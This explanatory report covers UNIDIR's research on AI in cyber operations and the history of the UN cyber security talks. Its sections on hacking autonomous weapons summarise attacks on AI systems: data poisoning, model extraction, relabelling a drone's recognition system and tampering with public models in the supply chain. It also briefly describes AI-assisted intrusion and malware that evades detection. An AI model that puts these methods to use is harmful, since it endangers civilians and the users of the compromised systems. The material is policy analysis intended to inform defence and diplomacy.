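# UNIDIR's work on artificial intelligence in cyber operations and the UN talks on cyber security

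## What is UNIDIR, and what does it do for the UN's cyber security talks?

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), founded in 1980 and based in Geneva, studies arms control and international security and supports the diplomats who negotiate about them. Much of its work concerns nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons, but since about 2010 it has also worked on the security of computer networks. UN diplomats say "information and communications technologies" (ICTs) where most people say "cyber". UNIDIR examined how artificial intelligence (AI) changes this field in a 2017 study of autonomy in cyber operations (activities in or through computer networks by a state or a group it controls) and a 2024 model of how AI affects the steps of a network intrusion. It has also advised and briefed the states that have been negotiating for more than twenty years over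 how governments should behave in cyberspace.

### Status and money

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN, so its publications do not commit the UN to a position. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, Persi Paoli and colleagues, 2026), UNIDIR's survey of cyber threats in 2025, carries the usual notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the UN, UNIDIR or its sponsors.

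Nearly all of UNIDIR's funding is voluntary, with a modest sum from the UN's regular budget. According to its *Funding and support* page, 44 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, gave $12 million in 2025, while the institute puts its needs at $16.9 million. Donors can earmark a gift for one subject or let UNIDIR decide how to spend it, and the unearmarked part has been shrinking. A 2024 UN document on the institute's work describes that decline, along with the general uncertainty of voluntary funding, as a risk to UNIDIR's autonomy.

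UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme covers both cyber security and AI. Mraz and colleagues list the funders of the cyber work as Canada, Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft. The list in UNIDIR's factsheet *Cyber Policy Portal* (September 2024) includes the United Kingdom and the Russian Federation, but not Canada or Norway. China and the United States are on neither list, although both contribute to the institute as a whole.

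Every government on these lists takes part in the talks, so UNIDIR is partly funded by the parties it advises, and the funders of its cyber work are mostly European. None of this shows that a funder has changed a finding. Funding is more likely to affect the choice of subjects, since an earmarked gift pays for one project and leaves another without staff. Microsoft is both a funder and a source. Mraz and colleagues took their chart of the most heavily targeted sectors from a Microsoft report, which they credit under the chart, and there is no sign that the figures are wrong. Microsoft has also campaigned for rules of its own, including a "Digital Geneva Convention".

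### From a Russian resolution to a permanent body

Russia brought cyber security to the UN in 1998, when it sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on ICTs and international security, but at first it struggled to persuade other governments that the topic mattered. Kerstin Vignard, then deputy to UNIDIR's director, recalled this at a conference summarized in UNIDIR's *ICTs in the Context of International Peace and Security* (Mueller, 2017).

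A series of Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) followed. These are UN groups of limited membership that study a set subject and report on it. Six GGEs on cyber security met behind closed doors between 2004 and 2021, with 15 member states at first and 25 by the end. (A separate and more open GGE deals with autonomous weapons.) A group's findings counted only if all its members agreed to them, and the first group, in 2004 and 2005, failed to reach agreement. WiredGov's *UN Norms* (2026), a reposted commentary on the talks, attributes this failure to American opposition.

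The second group agreed on a brief report in 2010, part of which came from bargaining. James Lewis, who had worked with the groups of 2010, 2013 and 2015, told the 2017 conference that the report included capacity-building (help for states that lack the skills or institutions to protect their networks) because a single state insisted on it. Each of the later reports had a full section on capacity-building. The third group affirmed in 2013 that international law applies to what states do with ICTs, and the fourth added 11 voluntary norms in 2015.

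The talks then stalled, and the fifth group finished in June 2017 with no agreement on substance. The hardest question was how international law applies: when a state may act in self-defence, how the law of armed conflict works in a network, and what countermeasures a wronged state may take. Vignard thought the split was already visible in the 2015 report, where the experts only took "note" of the principles of humanitarian law and did not agree that they apply. She advised readers to look for what these reports leave out.

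By then states were objecting to the format itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, pointed out that fewer than a quarter of the 193 member states had ever sat in a cyber GGE. Vignard argued that such groups could not go on indefinitely, because a growing number of states felt shut out and some newcomers wanted to reopen what earlier groups had settled.

In late 2018 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, set up both a sixth GGE and an Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), which every member state may join. The Media Foundation for West Africa's *Policy brief on African Participation in OEWG* (2022) treats the creation of two bodies as a sign that states could not agree on one process. Both bodies still produced reports in 2021 that endorsed the 2015 recommendations. A second OEWG ran from 2021 to July 2025. Its final report reaffirmed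 the norms and the place of international law, put capacity-building at the centre of the UN's work, and created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026.

WiredGov's commentary treats 2015 as the high point of the UN's cyber security talks. That seems right for new rules, but the working groups brought the whole UN membership into the discussion, which the expert groups could not do.

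### The framework of responsible State behaviour

The agreed results are called the framework of responsible State behaviour. UNIDIR's *National Survey of Implementation of United Nations recommendations on responsible use*, a questionnaire for governments, traces the framework to the reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015 and divides it into international law, norms, confidence-building measures and capacity-building. Confidence-building measures are steps, such as exchanging contact points, that make states less likely to misread each other. UNIDIR's commentary *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* (2026) adds a fifth part, the study of existing and potential threats. According to the commentary, governing the area where AI and ICT security meet does not clearly fit any of the five.

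International law is binding on states, but the 11 norms are political promises, and how much they require of states is often unclear. Under norm (c), for example, states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for acts that breach international law by means of ICTs. Suppose the intelligence service of one country rents a server in a second country and uses it to shut down hospitals in a third. It is unclear whether the second country has broken the norm if it didn't know about the server, or if it was warned but had no one able to investigate. A 2021 UNIDIR paper on due diligence compared national readings of the norm and found no agreement on its scope, on what counts as knowing, or on how serious an act must be. States also disagreed on whether the norm is voluntary, since some think it reflects a duty under international law.

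### What UNIDIR does for the groups

Most of the evidence about UNIDIR's part in the talks comes from UNIDIR itself. In 2024 the General Assembly acknowledged a "significant contribution" by the institute to thinking on disarmament and international security, as quoted in its annual report (UNIDIR, 2025), but this referred to all of UNIDIR's work, not only cyber. The United Nations document of 2024 is more specific but narrower. It reports that the UN's regular budget funded quarterly briefings to all the UN's regional groups and three events in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

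UNIDIR's own account goes much further. Vignard told the 2017 conference that the institute had been the consultant to every cyber GGE so far except the first. The consultants and the group's secretary, an official of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, were the only people in the meetings not attached to a national expert. The GGEs published a mandate at the start and a report at the end, but no record of what happened in between, so outsiders cannot tell how far the consultants shaped a given text.

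According to *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*, an entry in Digital Watch's online guide to digital policy, UNIDIR gives technical and expert advice to the chairs of both the GGE and the OEWG on subjects from norms to the design of future talks. Parts of the entry repeat UNIDIR's description of itself almost word for word, so it is weak independent confirmation.

UNIDIR's work for the OEWGs is easier to see, because it did much of it in public. In 2023, to help the OEWG, it published a study of how to run a global directory of points of contact, the officials whom other governments can call during an incident. The study set out options and drew lessons from existing directories. By July 2026, delegates at the Global Mechanism were discussing the Points of Contact Directory as a standing item. The timing suggests the study may have helped, though states might have built the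 directory anyway. Two other 2023 reports covered capacity-building. One listed the policies, structures, partnerships, skills and technology that a state needs to carry out the framework, and the other proposed that governments test their readiness against particular threats.

Alongside these studies, UNIDIR runs regional workshops on cyber crises, side events, a refresher session on the framework for OEWG delegates, and a training course on norms, international law and cyberspace. It schedules some of these activities to coincide with the negotiations. UNIDIR scheduled a preview of Mauritius's national position on international law for the opening day of the Global Mechanism's first substantive meeting, in July 2026, and launched a collection of good practices on gender in cyber security two days later. UNIDIR (2026) reported that engagement in its events of all kinds had more than doubled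 in 2025.

UNIDIR's main cyber event is the Cyber Stability Conference, which it dates to 2012. Mueller called the 2017 edition the fifth annual one, which fits a 2012 start only if the series missed a year or the count began later. The conference's themes follow the negotiations closely: the future of institutional dialogue in 2020, the two parallel processes in 2021, and the UN Charter in 2023. The 2024 edition supplied material for the threat survey by Mraz and colleagues, and the 2026 edition took place on 4 and 5 May during Geneva Cyber Week.

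The 2017 conference is a decent test of UNIDIR's neutrality. It met in New York to discuss the failure of the fifth GGE a few months earlier. Germany and Switzerland paid for it, and a German diplomat, Karsten Geier, had chaired that GGE. But the panel on international law had speakers from Temple University in the United States, Moscow State University, and research institutes in India and Malaysia. UNIDIR would have picked a different panel if it had wanted to push the funders' line.

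### The Cyber Policy Portal

UNIDIR's best-known product for diplomats is the Cyber Policy Portal, a website launched in January 2019. It profiles the cyber policy of each of the 193 UN member states and of bodies such as the African Union and the European Union. In a user guide, UNIDIR (2024) traces the portal to the *Cyber Index*, a 2013 survey that showed the institute the need for a resource it could keep updating. A few months after the launch, Demidov (2019), in *UNIDIR Cyber Policy Portal at A Glance*, put the portal's contents at over 2,000 pages. The September 2024 factsheet reports more than 80,000 visits since the launch, or about 40 a day.

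A national profile has four headings, which UNIDIR's *Glossary* defines:

- Cybersecurity policy holds strategy documents and the plans for carrying them out.
- Structure names the agency in charge, the key posts, other departments with a role, and the national team that responds to computer emergencies.
- Legal framework covers legislation in force and any official statement on how international law applies to cyberspace.
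- Cooperation takes in treaties, UN processes, agreements with other states, joint activities and memberships of international organisations.

Staff gather the entries from official public sources and from material that governments send in. According to UNIDIR's *About* page, they try to trace each item to the original government document and, if they cannot, check it against several secondary sources. The programme decides which documents to include and how to label them. Governments can propose corrections, and UNIDIR's *Technology to build confidence and transparency in cyberspace* (2021) attributes over 100 profile updates in half a year to cooperation with them. The same post reports that the GGE and the OEWG recognised the portal in 2021 as a tool for building confidence. UN translators produced the interface in the six official UN languages, and users can translate individual summaries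 into other languages with a built-in tool.

Estonia's profile shows how the portal can help readers and where it can mislead them. The strategy documents section covers the government's goals. The portal's linked database holds Estonia's third national cybersecurity strategy, which sets out objectives, tasks and the division of roles, and draws on lessons from two earlier periods, 2008–2013 and 2014–2017. The structure section lists who carries out this work and whom to contact after an incident. The legal framework section shows whether Estonia has published a view on international law, and the cooperation section lists its agreements and projects with others. Readers can also compare Estonia with up to two other states. However, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications of Estonia has since issued a fourth strategy, the *Cybersecurity Strategy 2024–2030*, so a reader who relied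 on the third would be describing past policy. The date of last review, at the top of each profile, helps readers judge whether it is current. In June 2026 the United Kingdom's page still gave May 2024.

A more serious limit is that the portal relies on published documents, so it cannot list the doctrines that governments keep secret, which are the ones other states worry about most. In a 2022 paper on India, UNIDIR found no publicly known doctrine for conducting cyber operations abroad, though the country's institutions for such work were developing fast.

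The database, which UNIDIR added in 2023, lets users search the full text of the documents behind the profiles, in over 50 languages. UNIDIR warns that it leaves out anything without a publicly available PDF. In the National Survey, from 2022, governments themselves list what they have done under each of the four parts of the framework and where they lack the means. They may publish their answers on their profile or keep them private. UNIDIR promises in the blank form, *National Survey of Implementation* (2022), not to edit submissions before release, which protects governments from interference but also means that a published answer is a government's own claim about itself.

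The cyber portal's profiles have no category for AI policy. Cyber strategies that discuss AI are included as cyber strategies, and a full-text search of the database should find the relevant passages. UNIDIR runs a separate site for AI policies, the AI, Peace and Security Portal (formerly the AI Policy Portal). It also has profiles of all 193 states and, according to Digital Watch, concentrates on military and security uses of AI. UNIDIR's factsheet *Artificial Intelligence Policy Portal* (2024) listed the same funders for this site as for the cyber portal, including Russia and Microsoft.

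UNIDIR now uses AI to write part of the cyber portal. The portal's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* section has summaries of the new body's meetings. Staff produce these with AI tools from meeting notes and public material, then review and correct them. UNIDIR warns that errors or omissions may remain and asks readers to report them. It also cautions that the states named are only examples, so a state's absence from a list does not indicate its views.

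The warning is justified. The summary of the July 2026 meeting cites France for the point that AI makes malicious operations faster and easier, and Malaysia for a plan to move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Both references lead to the same moment in the transcript (2:18:16), so at least one is probably wrong. The link to the meeting's agenda leads to a folder on somebody's computer, which looks more like a human mistake than a machine's. Neither error shows that the summary misreports what a delegation said, but anyone who wants to quote France or Malaysia has to find the passage in the transcript.

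## What did UNIDIR conclude about autonomy in cyber operations?

UNIDIR's main study of autonomy in cyber operations is *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 16-page paper from 2017 that grew out of a meeting of experts in November 2015. In it, Vignard looked at cyber operations alongside autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. She argued that the two affect each other in ways diplomats were overlooking, but she did not want the UN to merge its debates about them.

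### Two groups with almost no contact

By 2017 autonomous weapons and cyber security each had their own Group of Governmental Experts, but the groups had little in common besides the name. States had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Campaigners and invited scientists took part. Much of the discussion was about how much control a human must keep over a weapon, and about Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The cyber groups did not discuss human control or Article 36, and they admitted no observers, not even other governments. Foreign ministries usually sent officials from different departments to the two sets of talks.

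Vignard complained that each group treated its own technology as if it were developing in isolation, so neither was likely to examine how the two interact. In late 2016 the CCW states partly acknowledged the overlap when they noted that the risks cyber operations pose to autonomous weapons deserved further thought, but this did not cover cyber operations that are themselves autonomous.

### Early examples of autonomous hacking

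An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software or hardware. People used to find the flaw and write the code by hand, which can take months. In automatic exploit generation, a program looks for the flaw and produces a working exploit by itself.

In 2016 the US military research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines. Each machine had to find and repair flaws in its own software within seconds while attacking the same kinds of flaws in its opponents' software. The US Department of Defense later hired the team that built the winning machine, Mayhem, to look for flaws in military software. Vignard took the contest as a sign of where cyber operations were heading. That view has held up, since AI agents now find and exploit flaws in real software.

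The evidence for Vignard's other example, MonsterMind, is much weaker. Her paper presents the programme as an allegation and does not confirm it. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, alleged that the agency was developing a system that might strike back automatically at the source of an attack. He feared that a mistake could start a war. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so the apparent source may be a server in a country that had no part in the attack.

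She also asked when an automated response becomes an autonomous one, and answered that machine learning makes the difference. Governments have mostly used a different test. The US and CCW definitions depend on whether a system can select and engage a target without a human, not on whether it learns, so a fairly simple program with fixed rules could count as autonomous.

### What cyber operations and autonomous weapons have in common

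Vignard listed five shared features, beginning with a dependence on learning algorithms. Code determines what both robots and software agents do, although a robot has sensors and a body and a software agent exists only in a network. She cited AlphaGo Zero to show how fast the code was improving. The program taught itself the board game Go and within days outplayed a predecessor trained on human games. But she cautioned that because programmers set the limits of a game, success there is poor evidence of how a system will cope with an enemy who is trying to fool it.

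The next feature is the dominance of private companies, which employ most of the experts and do most of the research. Armed forces once passed technology to civilian industry, but now they often adopt technology from it. Yet companies had no formal role in either set of security talks. This description still fits AI development well. Her account of who was setting the rules is more dated. She named OpenAI among the non-profit organisations leading on norms, but it has since become one of the largest commercial developers.

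Third, malicious actors such as criminals can already buy and sell exploits, so they have a reason to look for new ones. Advanced autonomous weapons are harder for them to get, although they might build crude ones from commercial parts.

Fourth, neither field suits traditional arms control, which limits or counts physical things. Anyone can copy software almost instantly, and a list of forbidden programs would be out of date before states agreed on it. Vignard's example was the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates export controls. Its attempt to restrict intrusion software hindered legitimate security research.

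Vignard overstated the case when she described zero-day exploits, which use a flaw unknown to the software's maker, as "worthless once announced, discovered or used". One of her own footnotes suggests otherwise. Hackers stole an exploit called EternalBlue from a government agency and leaked it, and it became part of the WannaCry ransomware of May 2017. A published exploit keeps working on any system where the flaw has not been fixed.

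The last shared feature is the difficulty of testing and verification. A system that keeps learning after it is tested may no longer behave as it did in the test. Inspectors would struggle to tell military code from civilian code, and states and companies would not want to show them either kind. Vignard wrote that there was no way to verify that a neural network would perform as requested. That was fair if she meant a guarantee, but testing can still provide useful evidence, and the US military now requires it for autonomous weapons. She also suggested that distributed ledgers such as blockchain might help with verification. The CCW group's draft of December 2025 has no such scheme and relies on each state to do its own legal reviews and tests.

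### An arms race between weapons and hackers

According to the paper, more autonomous weapons give an opponent a reason to invest in hacking, since a single flaw may be present in every weapon of the same type. An exploit could remain unnoticed in a weapon until it is needed, whereas an ordinary counter-strike may give some warning. The owner then hardens the weapon, the opponent looks for a better exploit, and so on. Vignard thought this cycle could be destabilising because states had no shared understanding of the rules in either field.

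Vignard also listed cyber operations as a driver of autonomy in conventional weapons, but the only hint of a reason is in a footnote about jammed communications. If an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator, an armed force has a reason to build weapons that need no link. Cyber and electronic attacks would then push armies towards more autonomy, which makes hacking more attractive. The logic is sound, but Vignard offered no evidence of how much this cycle contributed to either autonomy or hacking.

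### Flash conflict

The paper's most original argument concerns fast systems that react to each other. Trading programs sometimes cause "flash crashes" on stock markets, in which prices collapse before anyone can step in. The interaction between programs can cause a crash even when each one follows its own rule correctly. Vignard warned that competing military systems could escalate in the same way and produce a "flash conflict".

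Her best-known example involves two booksellers on an online marketplace who both let programs set their prices. A developmental biology textbook that normally sold for less than $40 reached more than $23 million before somebody noticed. The paper does not give the pricing rules, but a simple pair would have this effect. Suppose the first program always undercuts the second by 1%, and the second always charges 30% more than the first. Each round multiplies the second seller's price by 0.99 × 1.30, or about 1.29. Starting from $40, it passes $23 million in round 53.

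Prices keep rising only if the product of the two multipliers is greater than one. If the second program had matched the first, each round would have multiplied the price by 0.99 and the book would slowly have become cheaper. Similarly, a flash conflict would require two military systems to answer each attack with a stronger one, at least on average, and their governments would have to let them do so without asking. A system that can only block traffic or disconnect a server cannot take part in such an escalation for long.

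The analogy is doubtful for other reasons too. A program can keep raising a price without using anything up, but a cyber attack requires access to the target and an exploit that works there, and a missile battery eventually runs out of missiles. The booksellers' programs could also read each other's prices exactly, while a system that defends a network has to guess who is attacking and how serious the attack is. A wrong guess might end the spiral, or it might bring in a third country.

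Speed may matter less in the textbook case than the comparison with stock markets suggests. At one round a day, the invented sellers would need under eight weeks to reach $23 million, so the price would get that high because nobody was checking it. A conflict that escalated that slowly would give governments time to call each other, which is what the UN's directory of contact points is for. But the analogy understates the danger in one respect, because a government can't take back a strike, whereas the sellers could correct the price and nobody had to buy the book.

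Vignard cited no military example of a flash conflict, so the idea was a hypothesis in 2017. The mechanism is real, but the conditions for it are hard to meet. She also wrote that an attacker might set off a spiral on purpose, or that systems within one country's forces might clash because different suppliers built them. Using the same code everywhere would reduce such surprises, but then one flaw would affect every weapon.

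### Hacking autonomous weapons

The argument that autonomous weapons will be vulnerable to hacking is better supported. Michael Gilmore, then head of the Pentagon's weapons testing office, reviewed US weapons in 2014 and found significant cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all those tested. The Stuxnet malware had already destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site.

According to Vignard, autonomy makes the problem worse in several ways. If a weapon is out of radio contact, its operators may not know that someone has tampered with it, and may be unable to repair or recall it. The longer it stays out, the more time an attacker has. Once operators get used to machines making good but surprising choices, they no longer take odd behaviour as a sign that something is wrong. An attacker may also be able to fool the weapon without breaking into it. A small change to a stop sign can make a driverless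 car's image recognition read it as a different sign, and a similar trick might make a weapon misjudge its target.

In 2023 Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a UNIDIR study meant to prepare the ground for confidence-building measures, set out these attacks in much more detail. It groups them by what the attacker is after:

- Confidentiality attacks extract information. An attacker who sends a model enough inputs and records the answers can build a close copy of it, or find out whether a particular item was in its training data.
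- Integrity attacks cause mistakes. The attacker may corrupt the training data or alter what the system sees later. In one experiment, researchers made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle.
- Availability attacks slow a system down or stop it, for example with inputs that make a neural network use far more energy than normal. This is most dangerous for systems that must react in real time.

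Puscas also described how attackers could exploit supply chains. Developers often adapt models that somebody else has trained, so an attacker who tampers with a popular public model may reach many products at once. An attacker may also find it easier to break into the company that makes a drone than into the drone itself.

One of the study's invented scenarios illustrates how human control can fail to prevent a mistaken strike. An attacker changes the labels in an armed drone's recognition system, and the drone identifies civilian buses as military vehicles with high confidence. The operators make the final decision, but they are under time pressure and relying on information from a corrupted system. They approve the strike, and it hits the buses. In another version, the attacker only paints military insignia on the buses. The operators realise what has happened and switch off target recognition,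 so the buses are safe, but the attacker has taken away one of the drone's main functions.

Defence is difficult. In one study cited by Puscas, researchers wrote several versions of an attack in an afternoon, each in fewer than 20 lines of code. The usual fix is to retrain the model against a known attack, which can leave it open to others. But some attacks take large amounts of data and long trial and error, and altered images are often not the most likely form of attack. Much of the evidence also comes from laboratories. For example, researchers who used patterned patches to hide military aircraft from image recognition added them to aerial pictures, not to a real aircraft. So Vignard was right that autonomy brings new weaknesses, but it is still unclear how often an enemy could exploit them in battle.

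### Can a hacking program be an autonomous weapon?

Vignard left this question open and set out two answers. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed a working definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and attack targets without human intervention". The definition doesn't require a physical object. A program that spread through a country's networks, looked for the controls of power stations, picked one and destroyed its generators would have selected and attacked a target. The only question left would be whether the program was a weapon, which the definition does not settle. Vignard pointed out that Stuxnet caused physical damage and that such damage could be fatal, in answer to governments that might say hacking doesn't kill.

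The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, explicitly excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". Vignard cited unnamed people familiar with the drafting, who said cyber was left out because addressing it would have delayed rules that the military urgently needed for robots.

The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the exclusion in slightly different words. By then the rules for robots had been in force for ten years, so urgency could no longer explain the exclusion. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for policy on emerging capabilities, said that several other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw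 no need to add a cyber requirement "at this time".

Neither explanation is an argument that a hacking program is not a weapon. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Because of the exclusion, a hacking program with the same freedom to choose targets needs no such approval under the directive. Other policies may be just as strict, but Horowitz did not name them. The Department of Defense did address the hacking of autonomous weapons. Its 2023 text requires cybersecurity for them and asks that their AI withstand adversarial attacks and false signals.

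The CCW group has avoided the question. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of December 2025, never mentions cyber operations. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons combined with other components that together can find, choose and attack a target while no human operator intervenes. Another clause allows for excluding certain types of system later. Parts of the draft are clearly written for physical weapons. For example, states may keep only the smallest number of unlawful systems needed for training and must then destroy them, but a limit on quantity means little for software that anyone can copy.

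The group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal commentator Aurel Sari quotes the new definition, which requires that a system be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The definition does not mention cyber operations. It would exclude a program that can only steal data, but it might cover one that could cause a deadly explosion at a chemical plant, if states accept that the program is a weapon.

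Sari is more concerned with software that supports ordinary weapons. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the final text refers to components "operating together". Read literally, the new wording could cover a data-processing program simply because it can feed a targeting network. The group's chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

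No one seems to have pressed for a clearer answer on cyber. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states in August to preserve the draft definition and raised no point about hacking. It called for extra rules on other matters, above all a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the definition is descriptive and does not bind future talks.

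### Why UNIDIR advised against a merger

Vignard advised the UN to keep its talks on cyber operations and autonomous weapons separate, arguing that cyber operations challenge basic concepts of the UN Charter, such as "territory" and "armed attack", while physical weapons do not. The technical case for a joint debate is fairly strong, though, and UNIDIR had made it. In an undated event agenda, UNIDIR described cyber and autonomous weapons as "on a convergent path" and asked what this meant for their separate legal frameworks.

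Autonomous machines can raise the same legal questions as hacking, and a hacked machine raises them all together. Puscas describes a surveillance drone whose navigation fails near a disputed border at a time of high tension, and it strays into the neighbouring country. The neighbour has to decide immediately whether this is an attack. If a hacker caused the failure, it also has to work out who was behind it.

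A better argument for keeping the talks separate is practical. The fifth cyber GGE had just collapsed, largely over how international law applies, and the CCW also works by consensus. In a merged process, one state's objection on cyber could have held up rules for armed drones. The CCW has struggled to reach agreement even without cyber operations on its agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a critical account of the treaty's review conference in November, where Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and the states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is still open.

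Keeping the two fields separate has a drawback, however. Vignard wanted officials in each field to follow the other, and warned that what CCW states decide about human control could influence the rules for autonomous cyber operations. Those states don't have to take this into account, and UNIDIR's recent help for CCW delegates covers only physical weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes a UNIDIR field manual that applies the law of armed conflict to realistic uses of autonomous weapons, with scenarios in the air, on land and at sea.

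## How does UNIDIR say AI changes cyber attack and defence, and has that held up?

After its 2017 study of autonomous hacking, UNIDIR took up the narrower question of which steps of a network intrusion AI helps with, and whom it helps more. In *Exploring the AI–ICT Security Nexus*, a short illustrated brief for diplomats, Persi Paoli and Dominioni (2024) concluded that AI helps attackers most before they reach a network and least once they are inside it, and that the reverse is true for defenders. This ranking still fits most of the misuse that companies have documented, but the reasons behind it are now weaker because they do not apply to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

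### The ICT Intrusion Path

Security specialists already had detailed models of an intrusion. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven steps. ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' techniques by purpose. Persi Paoli and Dominioni simplified these models for readers without technical training and added points from a closed expert workshop that UNIDIR held on 21 October 2024. Their ICT Intrusion Path groups the steps by where they happen relative to the network perimeter, which consists of the firewalls, log-in controls and other systems that separate an organisation's network from the internet.

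Outside the perimeter, attackers study the target and prepare their tools. Without AI, they search social media, public databases and criminal forums, then write, adapt or buy malicious code. AI makes the research much faster and helps less skilled attackers with the code. Defenders monitor many of the same sources for threats. AI can summarise threat reports for them and help them predict how the next attacker will try to get in.

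On the perimeter, attackers try to get in, often with a deceptive email. Their success used to depend on how well they could write one, but AI can now produce convincing messages, voices and video. Defenders without AI rely on filters that recognise known malware and on regular, time-consuming tests of their own systems. With AI, they can filter better, test continuously and notice when a logged-in user isn't behaving like the account's owner.

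Once inside, attackers without AI control the compromised machines by typing commands remotely, while trying not to attract attention. In 2024 Persi Paoli and Dominioni saw AI helping with only a few techniques at this stage, such as deceptive emails from one colleague's account to another. Defenders without AI investigate alerts one by one and often discover an intrusion late. AI can sort the alerts, suggest how to contain the intruder and draft the incident report.

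The simplification loses detail. According to the brief's notes, the inside layer covers nine of the 14 ATT&CK categories, the perimeter three and the outside two. "Inside" therefore includes everything from stealing passwords to destroying data, and AI could be useless for one and very good at another. Persi Paoli and Dominioni also left cloud services out of the detailed analysis. Many organisations keep their data there, and an attacker who logs in to a cloud service with a stolen password doesn't fit neatly into any of the three layers.

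### Why AI was supposed to help attackers least on the inside

Persi Paoli and Dominioni gave two reasons: an AI model needs a lot of training data, and attackers usually have little data about a network they have not yet entered. The ranking is reversed for defenders because they have plenty of data, since they can record normal activity on their network.

The other reason is that malware would have to carry an entire AI model to adapt to the defence by itself rather than follow fixed rules. Firewalls and detection systems would probably catch something that large, although the brief says smaller models might get past them.

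IBM researchers showed in 2018 that the limit on size was not absolute when they demonstrated DeepLocker, which the brief mentions as a possible new type of malware. It contains a small neural network that recognises the intended victim, and it stays hidden until it finds that victim. But recognising a victim is much simpler than planning an intrusion, and in 2024 a model that could plan one was far too big to hide.

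### The 2026 update

UNIDIR returned to the subject in its survey of threats in 2025, in which Mraz and colleagues covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI in defence. They described phishing messages tailored to each recipient and tools that can produce thousands of variants of a piece of malware. They also warned that an attacker who learns to fool an AI security tool can get past every defence that depends on it, so organisations should not rely on such tools alone.

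The survey also reprints the Intrusion Path as a table. The entries for the outside and the perimeter are close to those of 2024, but those for the inside differ much more. Persi Paoli and Dominioni saw AI helping there with "limited specific techniques". The new table lists AI automating credential theft, helping intruders gain higher privileges and move between machines, and rewriting malware in real time to avoid detection. In 2024 this last use was the least developed.

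The new entries may be more accurate, but the survey doesn't explain why they changed. It drops the ranking of the layers and the two reasons for it, and cites only the 2024 brief as the table's source. Nearly every entry states what AI "can" do, without saying whether anyone has done it. The table also omits AI agents, which the brief had listed as a possible development.

Some of the evidence is also too old for a survey of 2025. Mraz and colleagues report widespread use of AI in social engineering (tricking people into giving access) "last year", but the article they cite is from October 2024 and is about what AI could do. They cite a security company's blog post from April 2024 for the claim that malicious actors used AI to develop malware that adapts in real time. The next endnote cites a demonstration that another company built in 2023.

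### The password figure and other company data

The survey's main statistic on AI-assisted attacks is wrong in several ways. Mraz and colleagues say Microsoft reported a rise in password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts, from about 3 billion attempts a month in 2023 to 30 billion a month in 2024. They call this "a trend driven largely by AI-enabled automation".

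Their endnote leads to a blog post by CoreView, a company that sells security tools for Microsoft 365. In the post, *Cyber Attack Vectors in Microsoft 365*, Michev (2024) dated the rise to the first quarter of 2024. The version of the post updated in May 2025 doesn't mention AI. But the numbers come from the *Digital Defense Report 2023*, in which Microsoft (2023) dated the rise to 2023. Another Microsoft page gives the first quarter of that year. The original figure covers all attempted password attacks, not only spraying.

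None of these sources names AI as the cause. Practical 365's *Our Favorite Holiday*, a commentary on the Microsoft report, notes that Microsoft gave no specific reason for the increase. In a summary of its findings, Microsoft blamed the prevalence of password attacks largely on weak security. Many organisations had not turned on multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. AI may have contributed, but UNIDIR had no basis for calling it the main cause.

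Password attacks don't seem to have stayed at 30 billion a month either. According to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*, Microsoft's 2024 report counted 7,000 blocked password attacks a second, or about 18 billion a month. The 2023 report gave an average of 4,000 a second, or about 10 billion a month. The 75% increase is serious but far less than tenfold.

The survey presents its 2025 figure for the cost of cybercrime as a fact, but it is almost certainly a projection. Mraz and colleagues write that the world economy lost close to $10 trillion to cybercrime that year, and credit a chart to Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company. In that chart the cost grows by exactly $1.07 trillion a year from 2022 to 2027, and real losses don't rise so evenly.

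UNIDIR can hardly avoid using company data, because Microsoft sees attacks on a vast number of accounts and no diplomat or research institute has anything comparable. But security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and each sees mainly its own customers. A count of attempts is also a poor measure of harm, because most attempts fail. In the password case, Microsoft's own report was accurate enough. Others introduced the mistakes when they repeated it, and checking the original would have caught them.

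### Agents inside the perimeter

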